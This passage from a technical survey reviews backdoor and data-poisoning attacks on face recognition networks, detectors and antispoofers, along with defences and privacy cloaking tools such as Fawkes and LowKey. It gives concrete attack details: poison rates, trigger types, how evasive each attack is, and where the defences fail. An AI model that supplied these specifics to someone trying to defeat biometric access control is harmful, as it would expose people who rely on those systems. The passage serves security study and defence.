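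Here $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the loss on the altered photos of Alice with their correct label, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss for identifying Bob in sunglasses as Alice. Each gradient determines the direction in which training would change the network's weights. When the two directions agree, training on correctly labelled photos of Alice also trains the network to identify Bob in sunglasses as Alice.

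Dao and colleagues tested this on ten volunteers and seven accessories, with an attacker who knew the network's architecture. They altered 5% of the target's photos, which is about 0.5% of the training set if everyone has the same number of photos. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, the attack succeeded 85% to 99% of the time across the five pairs. At 8/255, the success rate fell to between 0% and 23% for four of the pairs. The larger changes left visible grain in the photos, so the poisoning was visible even though the labels were correct. A smoother kind of change worked better, raising success at 8/255 from 52% to 98% for one pair.

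The fifth pair was unusual in that sunglasses made the network mistake the attacker for the target 26% of the time even without poisoning, apparently because the target wore eyeglasses in some training photos. An attacker could look for such accidental links and strengthen them.

The backdoor also activated by accident. In one test, other volunteers who put on the sunglasses passed as the target 14% of the time, although a modified attack lowered this to 2.5%. When the trigger was a fake beard, similar-looking objects activated the backdoor about half the time. Such mistakes could lead users to report a problem.

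*Narcissus (2022)* describes another clean-label attack, which needs photos of only the target class and control of at most 0.05% of the training data. The paper claims that the attack works with triggers in the physical world, but Dao and colleagues object that it gives too little detail about those tests to support firm conclusions.

### What defences assume

A defender can search the training photos for poison, search the finished model for a backdoor or check each probe for a trigger. General-purpose defences exist for all three approaches. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a trigger search designed for faces, and *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents TrueBiometric, another defence designed for faces. Raj and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025,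 but a 2021 conference had already accepted it.

| Defence | What it assumes about the trigger | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned photos stand out statistically inside the network | The training photos and a network trained on them |
| STRIP | The trigger still works in a blend of two photos | The model's outputs and some clean photos |
| Neural Cleanse | A small change can turn any face into the target | The model's gradients and some clean photos |
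| Trigger search (Raj and colleagues) | The trigger resembles an accessory on a list | The model's gradients, some clean photos and the list |
| TrueBiometric, detection | The trigger looks unnatural | The photos and five vision-language models |
| TrueBiometric, correction | The trigger adds a limited change to the pixels | A classifier trained only on clean photos, and each photo's true label |

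General-purpose defences rely on assumptions that don't hold when the trigger is a real object. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed every model with a bandana or tattoo backdoor and nine in ten of those with a sunglasses backdoor. STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of the photos with triggers. Spectral Signatures found just over 40% of the poisoned training photos, and retraining without them lowered the attack's success by less than 2%. Wenger and colleagues suggest that networks already represent objects like these as ordinary features, so their internal representations of poisoned photos aren't unusual.

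By contrast, Spectral Signatures removed 97% of the poisoned photos in the clean-label attack and stopped it completely, although it also discarded 20% of the clean photos. Two similar filters removed 62% and 73% of the poisoned photos, but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. According to Dao and colleagues, a small subset of the poisoned photos causes most of the attack's effect, so removing most of them may not stop it.

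### Reconstructing the trigger

The search by Raj and colleagues starts by looking for a change $v$ that makes the model identify many different people as the same target $t$:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(w;\,x+v,\,t)\big] + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2\sum_i |v_i|$$

The total variation term favours smooth shapes, as it does in the design of adversarial glasses, and the last term keeps the change small. The result is usually a coloured smudge. The method then places each of 50 pictures of hats, masks, glasses and other accessories where it best fits the smudge, and counts how often each one fools the model. Starting from the smudge avoids trying every accessory in every position.

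Raj and colleagues tested the search on 50 DeepID models, each with a different backdoor. The search ranked the right type and colour of accessory among its top five candidates for 74% of the models, while trying positions by brute force did so for 56%. After they added 101 irrelevant objects to the list, these figures fell to 68% and 38%. For triggers that combined two objects, the search found the right ones only 20% of the time, but the combinations it found usually worked as triggers too.

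The method was much less reliable at deciding whether a model had a backdoor at all. It flagged 94% of poisoned models, but also half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues interpret these false alarms as accidental backdoors, which is plausible given what Dao and colleagues found with sunglasses. A buyer might want to know about such weaknesses, but a test that flags half of the clean models can't show that somebody tampered with a model. The experiments also used pictures of accessories added to photos, so they don't show how well the search would work for an object that people actually wore.

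### Asking vision-language models

TrueBiometric uses five vision-language models, which can describe images in words, to check each photo for anything suspicious, such as a sticker or unnatural makeup. If at least three flag the photo, the system treats it as poisoned. It can check both the training photos and each probe.

Wahida and colleagues tested the vote on 100 photos from each of two face collections. It caught all 27 poisoned photos and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean photos in one collection and 6% in the other. The result is encouraging, but 27 poisoned photos are too few to rule out a true miss rate of 10%. The vote also did not improve on GPT-4.1, one of the five models, which made no mistakes on either collection.

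The tests used hidden digital patches and digitally applied makeup. Ordinary sunglasses on a real face would be harder to detect, because nothing about them looks unnatural. Models that flagged all sunglasses would also flag many honest users.

TrueBiometric then tries to repair each suspicious photo. It uses projected gradient descent, a method attackers also use, to change the photo until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the correct name. Wahida and colleagues report that this worked for every poisoned photo. The repair step depends on trusted training data for that classifier, although they describe the system as needing none. It also requires the correct name in advance, which is what the system has to determine at login.

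The 100% repair rate is weak evidence that the repair step removed the trigger. Changes of 8/255 of the brightness range are often enough to make a network misidentify a face, and the repair step allowed changes of more than half the range. It could probably make the network output almost any name, whether or not the trigger was still there. A better test would be to train a new model on the repaired photos and measure whether the backdoor still worked.

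### When the system enrols strangers

In an open-set system, engineers discard the layer that holds the labels, so the main question about these experiments is how much of a backdoor remains. In the example with Bob and Alice, nothing would remain, because the weight of 40 is in Alice's column in that layer and the glasses have the same small effect on Bob's embedding as before the attack.

In an experiment that closely matches this example, Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers had already been trained on clean photos. They trained only the last layer on poisoned data, and 230 poisoned photos were enough for a success rate of 93%. The experiment tested the attack on a closed-set model, but an open-set system built from the same feature extractor would have no backdoor, because the attack did not change the extractor.

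The results for DeepID are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues trained the whole network on poisoned photos. Training could also have moved the embeddings of people in sunglasses towards Alice's column, and that change would survive the removal of the last layer. People wearing the sunglasses might then match one another, or match Alice if she enrolled. But they measured only which label the model chose, and a high success rate could come from a change in either the embeddings or the last layer. Wenger and colleagues trained the last two layers, which leaves the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

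Researchers have since attacked open-set extractors without requiring the target to be a training identity. The closed-set results apply more directly to antispoofers, which always sort faces into the same two classes, live and fake.

Some of the defences also depend on a fixed set of labels. Raj and colleagues search for a trigger separately for each label, and an open-set extractor has no labels to search. TrueBiometric's detection step would also work with open-set extractors, because it examines only the photos. But for a training set of 5.8 million photos, like one of those used for ArcFace, five models would each have to examine every photo, making 29 million examinations in total. At the false alarm rates in the face tests, they would wrongly flag between 70,000 and 320,000 clean photos.

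## Backdoors in models that recognise new people, and in full systems

An open-set system runs without the layer that assigns training labels, so a backdoor has to change the embeddings. Attackers usually try to make the model map anyone who shows the trigger, including people who weren't in the training data, to a reserved region of the embedding space.

### Reserving a region

An attacker uses an All-to-One backdoor in the same way as FIBA. An insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it can match them. But a poisoner can choose the object first and use training to make it move faces to one place in the extractor's feature space, whereas Chen and colleagues had to search for a pattern that already did this in an unmodified extractor.

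Margin-based losses such as ArcFace cause training to put the backdoor in the extractor. They scale every column and every embedding to length one, so no column can contain a weight of 40, as one did in the closed-set example. The target's column can still turn towards the poisoned photos, but those photos show many different people, and one column can't be close to all of their original embeddings. To lower the loss, training has to turn the embeddings of triggered faces towards the target's column. If each ends up within 30 degrees of that column, any two are at most 60 degrees apart, so they match each other at the toy threshold even though the column is gone.

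Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, an earlier version of their *SoK*, distinguish three kinds of extractor backdoor:

| Backdoor | Who can use the trigger | Whom they match | Must an insider enrol with the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-One | One chosen attacker | One chosen victim | No |
| All-to-One | Anyone | The insider | Yes |
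| Master face | Anyone | Anyone in the gallery | No |

A One-to-One backdoor isn't fully open-set, because photos of both the attacker and the victim must be in the training data. A master face would be the most dangerous of the three, since it needs neither an accomplice nor any knowledge of who is enrolled.

### From control of the loss to control of the data

In experiments that Voth and colleagues presented at the 2025 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, the attacker controlled both the training data and the loss function. A dishonest supplier with this control could add a term to the loss that directly penalises differences between the embeddings of triggered faces, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do.

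Le Roux and colleagues found that an attacker who controls only the training data can plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a random person from the training set as the target, adds the trigger to photos of other people and relabels those photos as the target. The developer then trains with an ordinary margin-based loss. The target only provides a common label for the poisoned photos and never has to enrol in the system under attack.

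The researchers tested five extractor architectures with the SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace losses. They counted an attack as successful when photos of two different people, both with the trigger, matched each other. Poison-label attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on standard test collections, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. With the threshold set to accept one in 1,000 different-person pairs, a clean ResNet50 extractor rejected 5.8% of same-person pairs, and one backdoored with a small patch trigger rejected 5.4%. At one in 10,000, the figures were 10.6% and 11.0%. A buyer who measured only these error rates would have no reason to suspect the poisoned model.

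Le Roux and colleagues backdoored extractors that had already been fully trained on clean data, by training them for 70 more passes through poisoned data. This resembles a company adapting an existing model to its own photos, so the main results apply less to a developer who trains a new extractor from scratch.

Clean-label attacks were much less reliable. A small patch on photos of the target, with the labels unchanged, succeeded at most 2.5% of the time on ResNet50 and 6% on RobFaceNet. A diffuse trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole face, succeeded 6% to 23% of the time on ResNet50 and 44% to 84% on RobFaceNet. One likely reason for the weak results is that the network already recognises the target and so learns little from the trigger, as in closed-set models. There may also have been very few poisoned photos. The clean-label poison rate was 30%, apparently of the target's own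 photos, which would mean about 20 poisoned photos for an average person in the training set.

One clean-label attack did succeed every time. Its trigger was a mask-like pattern first optimised on clean extractors, as in FIBA, so some of that success may have come from the pattern instead of the poisoning.

### How many poisoned images it takes

The training set, a cleaned collection called MS1MV2, contains 5,822,653 images of 85,742 people. Training updates the weights after each batch of 1,024 images. Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poison rate step by step for one extractor, MobileFaceNet, with a small patch as the trigger. The last column shows the range of success rates over seven test collections.

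| Poison rate | Poisoned images in the training set | Poisoned images per batch | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 291,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1 | 96–99% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.5 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.1 | 0.4–4% |

The attack still worked almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.0005, when only about every second batch contained a poisoned image. The paper's statement that success collapses below one poisoned image per batch is therefore slightly wrong. The collapse happens somewhere between one poisoned image every two batches and one every ten. The batch size was the same throughout, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images per batch from that of their share of the whole training set.

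For comparison, 57 photos in 600,000 were enough to plant a sunglasses backdoor in the closed-set DeepID. The attack on MobileFaceNet failed at that rate, about 0.0001. Open-set extractors may be harder to poison, but the networks, triggers and training methods differed too much to be sure.

At a poisoning rate of 0.0005, the attack adds 2,900 images to a single identity, a small part of MS1MV2 but far more than the average of 68 images per person. Le Roux and colleagues recommend capping the number of images per identity. A cap of 500 would have kept the attacker below 580 images, a number with which the attack failed in this test. It would also be easy to apply, since it only requires counting.

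### Why one face can't match everyone

The master-face attack also adds the trigger to many training photos, but it shuffles their labels at random, so that the trigger appears with every identity. The hope is that triggered faces will end up close to everyone. In another version, the attacker leaves the labels correct and adds a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{face}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|e_i - e'_j\|^2$$

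Here $L_{\text{face}}$ is the ordinary margin-based loss, $e_i$ are the embeddings of the $n$ clean photos in a batch, and $e'_j$ are those of the $m$ triggered photos. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term, which penalises any distance between the embeddings of triggered and clean photos.

The geometry of the embedding space limits both versions. As with morphs, an embedding that is equally close to $k$ perpendicular references has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{k}$ to each of them. The extra loss term pulls triggered faces towards the average of all the clean embeddings, which is close to almost no individual person's embedding.

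The experiments mostly support this. Success averaged at most 15.2% for diffuse triggers and reached at most 9.4% for patches, and the best results came from GhostFaceNetV2, an extractor that was already inaccurate. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that master-face backdoors don't work with current methods. This is reasonable for one-to-one verification, but in a one-to-many search, a trigger that matched 15% of references would match about 15 people in a gallery of 100. That would be enough for an attacker who doesn't need to match a particular person.

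*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), an older attack, did produce a master key. It targeted a Siamese network, which takes two photos and outputs whether they show the same person. The backdoor makes the network output "yes" whenever one of the photos shows a particular person, whose face is the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data gave a success rate above 90%, with 94% accuracy on clean pairs. The attacker had full control of the training. The attack probably worked because the network itself makes the decision. It can learn an exception for one face, whereas a system that compares embeddings by angle applies the same formula to every pair.

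The shuffled labels also unintentionally produced All-to-One backdoors, with success rates of up to 100%. A likely explanation is that when a trigger appears with every label, the extractor can't use it to predict anyone's identity, so training moves all triggered faces to the same neutral place. In tests of complete systems, the backdoor still worked with the diffuse trigger, where 85% of different-person pairs matched on average, but not with the patch, where only about 4% did.

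Shuffling is a problem for the proposed cap on images per identity, because at a poison rate of 5% it gives each identity only three or four poisoned photos.

### Backdoors in the detector and the antispoofer

An attacker can also poison the networks that process the picture before it reaches the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues designed two attacks on face detectors, with poison rates of 5% to 10%.

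In a face generation attack, the detector learns to treat a trigger pattern as a face. The system then crops the picture around the pattern and passes the crop to the extractor. If an insider has enrolled with the same pattern, the new crop matches the enrolled one, whoever is holding the pattern. An operator who looked at the enrolled crop would probably notice that it contains no face.

In a landmark shift attack, the detector finds the real face but predicts rotated positions for the eyes, nose and mouth. Alignment then tilts the face instead of straightening it. Faces tilted like this were rare in the clean extractor's training data, and it often gives different people similar embeddings. The two detector attacks succeeded up to 99.3% and 99.6% of the time in tests of the detectors alone.

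To poison an antispoofer, the researchers added a trigger to photos of spoofed faces and changed their labels to "live". With 10% of the training images poisoned, spoofs with the trigger passed more than 99% of the time. The accuracy of an antispoofer called AENet stayed at 95% to 96% with every trigger, but MobileNetV2's fell from 94.6% to 84.3% when the trigger was a pair of glasses. A developer would probably investigate a drop that large.

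### What survives the whole pipeline

A trigger that works on one network may still fail in a complete system, because another network may reject the picture. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 systems from two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors, and tested 15 attack scenarios with one poisoned network at a time. They measured a survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate} = P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{accepted as live}) \times P(\text{matched})$$

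The last factor is the share of different-person pairs that match when both people show the trigger.

The tables in the 2026 version appear to mislabel a column. They give the clean AENet antispoofer a false rejection rate of 96.0%, which would mean that it turned away almost every genuine user and would cast doubt on all the results. The 2025 version labels the same column as a false acceptance rate, and the tests of systems with a clean antispoofer used photos of live people, so the 96.0% is the share of live faces that AENet correctly accepted. This agrees with its overall accuracy of 95.3%. The survival rates use the share accepted, so the mislabelled column doesn't affect them.

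The extractor columns have the same problem, and correcting it makes the results look worse. Their "false rejection" figures for clean faces are false matches between different people. The rate was 0.7% for the IR-SE-50 extractor, about 4% for MobileFaceNet and 14% for RobFaceNet. These thresholds are far more lenient than those operators commonly use, which allow one false match in 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons.

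The most successful attacks in these tests used a diffuse trigger to shift the detector's landmarks. In a system with a MobileNetV1 detector, the AENet antispoofer and the MobileFaceNet extractor, the detector found 97.4% of triggered faces, the antispoofer accepted 97.6% of those, and 98.3% of pairs matched. Multiplying these rates gives a survival rate of 93.4%. Poisoning the extractor of the same system with a patch trigger gave a survival rate of only 19.8%, because the antispoofer accepted 20.5% of faces with the patch. The landmark attack also reached 92.3% with the stricter IR-SE-50 extractor, so the lenient thresholds don't explain its success with MobileFaceNet.

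The next table compares survival rates for the main attacks. The last two columns are for systems that use a MobileNetV1 detector and a ResNet50 extractor and differ only in their antispoofer.

| Poisoned network | Trigger | Average of all systems | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (false face) | Patch | 19.4% | 32.6% | 2.4% |
| Detector (false face) | Diffuse | 74.8% | 72.3% | 75.5% |
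| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Patch | 8.9% | 10.7% | 0.2% |
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Diffuse | 36.5% | 93.0% | 0.7% |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 36.5% | 25.9% | 19.3% |
| Antispoofer | Diffuse | 61.0% | 59.5% | 58.1% |
| Extractor (poison-label) | Patch | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.7% |
| Extractor (poison-label) | Diffuse | 64.1% | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| None (FIBA) | Patch | 24.3% | 22.9% | 25.3% |

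The diffuse landmark attack's average survival rate of 36.5% is misleading, because no system had a rate near it. The attack worked more than 80% of the time with AENet and about 1% of the time with MobileNetV2. In the MobileFaceNet system, switching the antispoofer from AENet to MobileNetV2 reduced the survival rate from 93.4% to 0.9%. But MobileNetV2 also wrongly rejected about 15% of live faces, compared with 4% for AENet.

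Diffuse triggers account for all the highest rates, but the researchers describe them as hard to use in real life because someone would have to cover their whole face in a faint, precise pattern. Among patches, poisoning the extractor did no better than FIBA, which does not modify any network. An attacker who already has an insider therefore gains little from poisoning the extractor, except being able to use a smaller or more ordinary-looking object.

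The survival rate also somewhat overstates how easily All-to-One attacks succeed. It counts one pass through the detector and antispoofer, but the attack requires two, one by the insider at enrolment and one by the attacker at login. If the same checks apply both times and each person gets one try, the rate for the patch attack on the extractor falls from about 20% to 4%, while the rate for the 93.4% attack falls only to 89%. An insider who can retry enrolment would recover most of the difference.

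The measure probably understates the danger of poisoned antispoofers. It tests whether two different people match, but the obvious way to use such a backdoor is to hold up a photo of Alice with the trigger on it, which needs no insider. The antispoofer accepts the photo as live, and the extractor correctly recognises Alice. A small patch that didn't make strangers match, and so had an average survival rate of 2.4%, still got 57% of spoofed photos past the antispoofer. For the attack to succeed, those photos must also match the real person's reference, and the researchers didn't report how often they did.

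Testing complete systems also exposed a failure that tests of single networks had missed. One poisoned GhostFaceNetV2 extractor performed normally by itself, but in a full system it matched 98% to nearly 100% of pairs of different people, even without a trigger. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the grey padding added during alignment activated the backdoor. An operator would notice this immediately, because the system would accept almost any stranger.

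### A sticky note on two different days

Most of these tests added the trigger digitally. For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues trained a MobileFaceNet backdoor with a beige sticky note as the trigger. They used varied views of the note in training so that it would work at different angles. They photographed ten people with the note nine times over two days, and ran the pictures through a system with a MobileNetV1 detector and AENet.

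With more than 50 pairs of different people, the survival rate was up to 70% for pictures taken on the same day, but only about 20% for pictures taken on different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to a real attack because an insider usually enrols long before the attacker arrives, though a 20% chance is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

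The backdoor also stopped working when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, or when bending made the light fall on it unevenly. Of the detector attacks, the false face worked reliably in front of a real camera. The landmark-shifting attack had the highest survival rate in simulation but was one of the least dependable in practice, because the landmarks flickered between their correct and rotated positions.

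### Poisoning an antispoofer with photos that look normal

Anyone who inspects the training photos can see a patch. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki tried to avoid this in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (September 2025). They chose a picture of a face on a display, the kind of spoof that an antispoofer is meant to reject, and used a neural network to hide its features in photos of live people. The altered photos look almost unchanged, and their label, "live", is correct. After training on them, the antispoofer should accept the chosen spoof and still reject other spoofs.

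The researchers tested two antispoofers, STDN and PatchNet, on the SiW and OULU-NPU video collections. Each row of the table gives the results for a different test protocol. The error rate is the average of the antispoofer's false acceptance and false rejection rates.

| Antispoofer and data | Live training photos replaced | Attack success | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
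| STDN, SiW | 50% | 100% | 12.7% | 19.1% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 100% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 43% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The poisoned photos may be hard to spot, but the attacker has to replace at least half of the live photos in the training set. This is plausible for a company that supplies the whole collection, but hardly plausible for an individual contributor. Le Roux and colleagues needed to poison only 10% of the images, although those images had visible triggers and false labels.

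The attack's success also depended on the antispoofer and the test. In one SiW protocol, it worked on PatchNet, but it worked on STDN only when overall accuracy fell. STDN's error rate at 50% rose by half according to the paper's table, although the paper describes it as almost unchanged. A developer comparing the model with an earlier one might well notice that rise. In each collection, the researchers used a single recording of one person as the trigger, so the tests don't show how often an attacker could get a spoof of an arbitrary victim accepted.

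### Changing the weights directly

Someone with access to a finished model can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi and Shamir, 2023) shows how to change a network's weights so that it makes mistakes only on specific people. Their own faces act as the trigger, so they don't have to wear anything.

Geometry helps explain how a small edit can be so selective. If someone changes the extractor to ignore the one direction in which Alice's and Bob's embeddings differ, their embeddings coincide and the system can't tell them apart. On the toy circle, this would ruin the system, because ignoring one of only two dimensions leaves almost nothing to distinguish anyone. But with 512 dimensions, any one direction accounts for only about 1/512 of the squared length of a typical stranger's embedding, so other people's results barely change.

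Weight editing and data poisoning suit different attackers. A poisoner may never see the model, but must get thousands of images into the training set and can't be sure that the model will learn the backdoor. Someone who edits the weights must be able to change the model, as a supplier or an intruder could, but can check the result before anyone uses it. Inspecting the training photos would not reveal the edit. Comparing the deployed file with a trusted copy would expose an intruder's edit, but not one that the supplier made before delivering the model.

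### Removing the identities that a network learns fastest

A defence can use the identity labels while an extractor is being trained, but a finished extractor has no labels to search. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that extractors learned the poisoned identity faster than the clean ones, and used this to design a defence called early identity pruning. Every 500 batches, the developer removes the identity the network has learned fastest, along with all its photos, until ten identities have been removed.

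The procedure takes 5,000 batches, which is less than one pass through MS1MV2. It also loses little data, since removing ten ordinary people would discard about 680 of the 5.8 million images. In tests on all five extractors, pruning removed the poisoned identity and the network then unlearned the backdoor, with the attack's success rate falling to zero by batch 3,000.

The reason for this success is less certain. The researchers suggest that simple triggers are easier to learn than faces, but the poisoned identity also appears far more often than any other. At their usual poison rate of 5%, each batch contains about 51 poisoned images, while an average person appears once in 84 batches. The network may learn the most frequent identity first. If so, counting the images per identity would catch the same attack before training began.

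Another limitation is that Le Roux and colleagues tested pruning on extractors trained from scratch, but planted most of their backdoors by further training extractors that already worked. Such an extractor recognises many of the clean identities from the start, so the poisoned identity may not stand out as the one it learns fastest. These tests therefore don't establish whether pruning would have stopped those attacks.

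They report no test against an adaptive attacker, who could try to make the poisoned photos harder to learn or split them among more than ten identities. The master-face attack already does something similar by shuffling labels, which leaves no single poisoned identity to remove. An obvious next experiment is to test whether pruning would stop that version.

### Comparing two models

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for extractors that are already trained. It runs two extractors on the same face, translates the embedding from one into the embedding space of the other, and compares the two embeddings. For an ordinary face, they should roughly agree. If Bob shows a trigger that only one extractor has learned, that extractor places him in the reserved region while the other still places him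 near his usual embedding, and the disagreement exposes the attack. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

Le Roux and colleagues report that the method has worked on One-to-One backdoors. They expect it to work on All-to-One backdoors too, but didn't test this. They object that running several networks in parallel may require too much computation for a deployed system, and that at least one network has to be clean. The computing load matters more for a door lock with a small processor than for a border agency. The requirement for a clean model may be slightly too strict, because two extractors with *different* backdoors should also disagree about a triggered face.

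The more serious difficulty is that two extractors can have the same backdoor. Developers often train on the same public collections, so a data-only attacker who poisoned one collection could affect both models. The models might then agree about the triggered face, and the comparison would miss the backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues report no test of model pairing against an attacker who tries this or otherwise designs the backdoor to avoid detection. An operator who uses the method should therefore choose extractors with separate training data, not just different architectures.

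## Altering one's own photos to mislead future face recognition

People can also use poisoning to protect themselves. Companies such as Clearview AI have copied billions of photos from social media and other websites, and they let the police and others search them. If Alice's photos are among them, a stranger who photographs her in the street may be able to identify her. She can't control the stranger's photo, but she can use cloaking, which means altering her own photos before she posts them so that a system built from them fails to recognise her later.

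Cloaking reverses the usual roles. Alice is the poisoner, and the adversary is the trainer, meaning whoever collects the photos and builds the system.

### How Fawkes moves a photo

The best-known cloaking tool is the work of Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*. For each photo $x$ that Alice wants to post, Fawkes takes a photo $x_T$ of someone whose embedding is very different from hers, and looks for a change $r$ that solves

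$$\min_{r}\ \|F(x+r) - F(x_T)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\,x+r) \le \rho$$

Here $d$ measures how different two images look to a human viewer, and $\rho$ limits that difference. Fawkes chooses the other person by comparing several candidates from a public photo collection and picking the one whose photos are furthest from Alice's.

Alice's problem is almost the same as Bob's when he edits an image file to impersonate someone, except that he alters the probe and she alters a photo that the trainer will use as a reference or a training example. Similarity depends equally on the embeddings of the probe and the reference, so moving either one can prevent a match.

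Suppose Alice's unaltered photos lie near 0 degrees on the toy circle, and cloaking moves the ones she posts to 150. When a street camera later captures her at 20 degrees, she is 130 degrees from her reference. Bob's reference at 90 is closer, but still outside the 60-degree limit. A system that applies this limit would find no match, while a classifier that always returns a name would label her as Bob.

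Fawkes is designed mainly for classifiers of that second type. In the main scenario, the trainer takes an existing feature extractor, adds a final layer with one output per person and trains it on the collected photos. The layer learns to associate Alice's name with the wrong part of the embedding space. The person in $x_T$ doesn't have to be in the system, but it helps if many other people are, because one of them is likely to be closer to Alice's real face than her cloaked photos are. Shan and colleagues found that cloaking protected users 68% of the time when the classifier was trained on only two people, and more than 99% of the time when it was trained on more than six.

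### Early results

When Alice and the trainer used the same extractor, the classifier misidentified every clean test photo of her. Cloaks made for one extractor shifted photos' features much less in another, so Shan and colleagues computed them on adversarially trained extractors, which tend to produce changes that transfer better. These cloaks gave 95% to 100% protection for every combination of extractors they tried, and 100% protection against networks trained from scratch on data that included the cloaked photos.

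They then tested three commercial services with photos of one of the paper's authors. They uploaded 50 cloaked photos to each service and checked whether it recognised 32 clean ones. The table shows the share of clean photos that each service failed to recognise.

| Service | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from an adversarially trained extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
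| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the source of the claim that Fawkes was 100% effective against leading services. It is based on one person's face.

Uncloaked photos that reach the trainer are a more serious problem, since friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of the user. When more than 15% of a user's photos in the training data were uncloaked, protection fell below 39%. Shan and colleagues suggest filling a second account with photos of someone else, altered so that their embeddings lie near those of the user's real photos. This kept protection above 87% as long as the trainer had uncloaked versions of fewer than 31% of the user's photos. The user must also maintain a fake identity that nobody connects to them.

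Blurring the training photos to counter the cloaks reduced the classifier's accuracy on other people by up to 18% but left protection above 98%. Training with a much more robust feature extractor than the one used to make the cloaks cut protection to 64%, although a more visible cloak restored it to 100%.

### Cloaking a gallery photo

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that large face recognition systems are usually open-set, so they don't train on each person they want to recognise. LowKey is therefore designed to change only the stored reference. It pushes the embedding of the altered photo $x'$ as far as possible from that of the original $x$:

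$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|F_i(A(x))-F_i(A(x'))\|^2 + \|F_i(A(x))-F_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

The sum covers $n=4$ extractors to help the change transfer to an unknown one. $A$ is face detection and alignment. $G$ is a blur, added so that the change still works if the trainer blurs the photo. The last term penalises visible differences from the original, scaled by $\alpha$.

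Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the gallery photos of 100 people and compared LowKey with Fawkes at its strongest setting. In the Amazon test, the gallery also contained photos of other celebrities and a million unrelated images. In the "top 50" column, the service succeeds if the right person is among the 50 closest matches, which is relevant when police review a list of suspects.

| Photos in the gallery | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, closest match |
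|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes therefore did far worse than its own paper reported, and had almost no effect on the top 50. This test is better evidence than the earlier one because it covers 100 people instead of one, though it comes from the makers of a competing tool.

Much of LowKey's effectiveness comes from using four extractors to compute its changes. When the researchers used only one, other extractors placed the right person among the top 50 matches up to 53% of the time. When they used all four, none of the eight extractors tested did so more than 5.5% of the time.

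### Hiding among other people's photos

Neither tool can change photos that a company has already copied. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) tries to protect people whose photos have been copied by having others post decoys. To protect Alice, for example, Dave alters a photo of himself so that its embedding lies close to Alice's, then posts it under his own name. If enough people do this, a search for Alice returns Dave and many others ahead of her own unaltered photos.

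The protectors compute decoys with projected gradient descent, aiming for a point $v$ near Alice's embeddings:

$$\min_{r}\ D\big(F(x+r),\,v\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |r_i|\le\varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the distance between embeddings scaled to length one. The choice of $v$ matters. In tests with 19 people and 50 clean photos of each, aiming every decoy at the same photo of Alice did little, and her own photo was still the closest match 80% to 90% of the time. When each decoy aimed at a randomly chosen photo of her, that fell to about 20%. Aiming at the average of her embeddings was somewhat less effective at hiding the closest match, but it pushed her photos out of longer lists of results with fewer decoys.

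These figures assume that the protectors have the company's extractor. Evtimov and colleagues didn't have the extractor behind Microsoft's service, but they still reduced correct identifications to under 10%. To do so, they needed 36 decoys for every clean photo and changes about 12 times as large as those that had worked on a known extractor. At that ratio, someone with 50 clean photos online would need 1,800 decoys. These should come from many people, because if Dave supplied most of them, the search would keep returning his name and he might face the consequences meant for Alice.

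Decoys also help only in a one-to-many search, because they leave Alice's own reference unchanged. Evtimov and colleagues say the method is suitable for creating doubt about who is in a picture, but not for people who must avoid discovery.

### What each method corrupts

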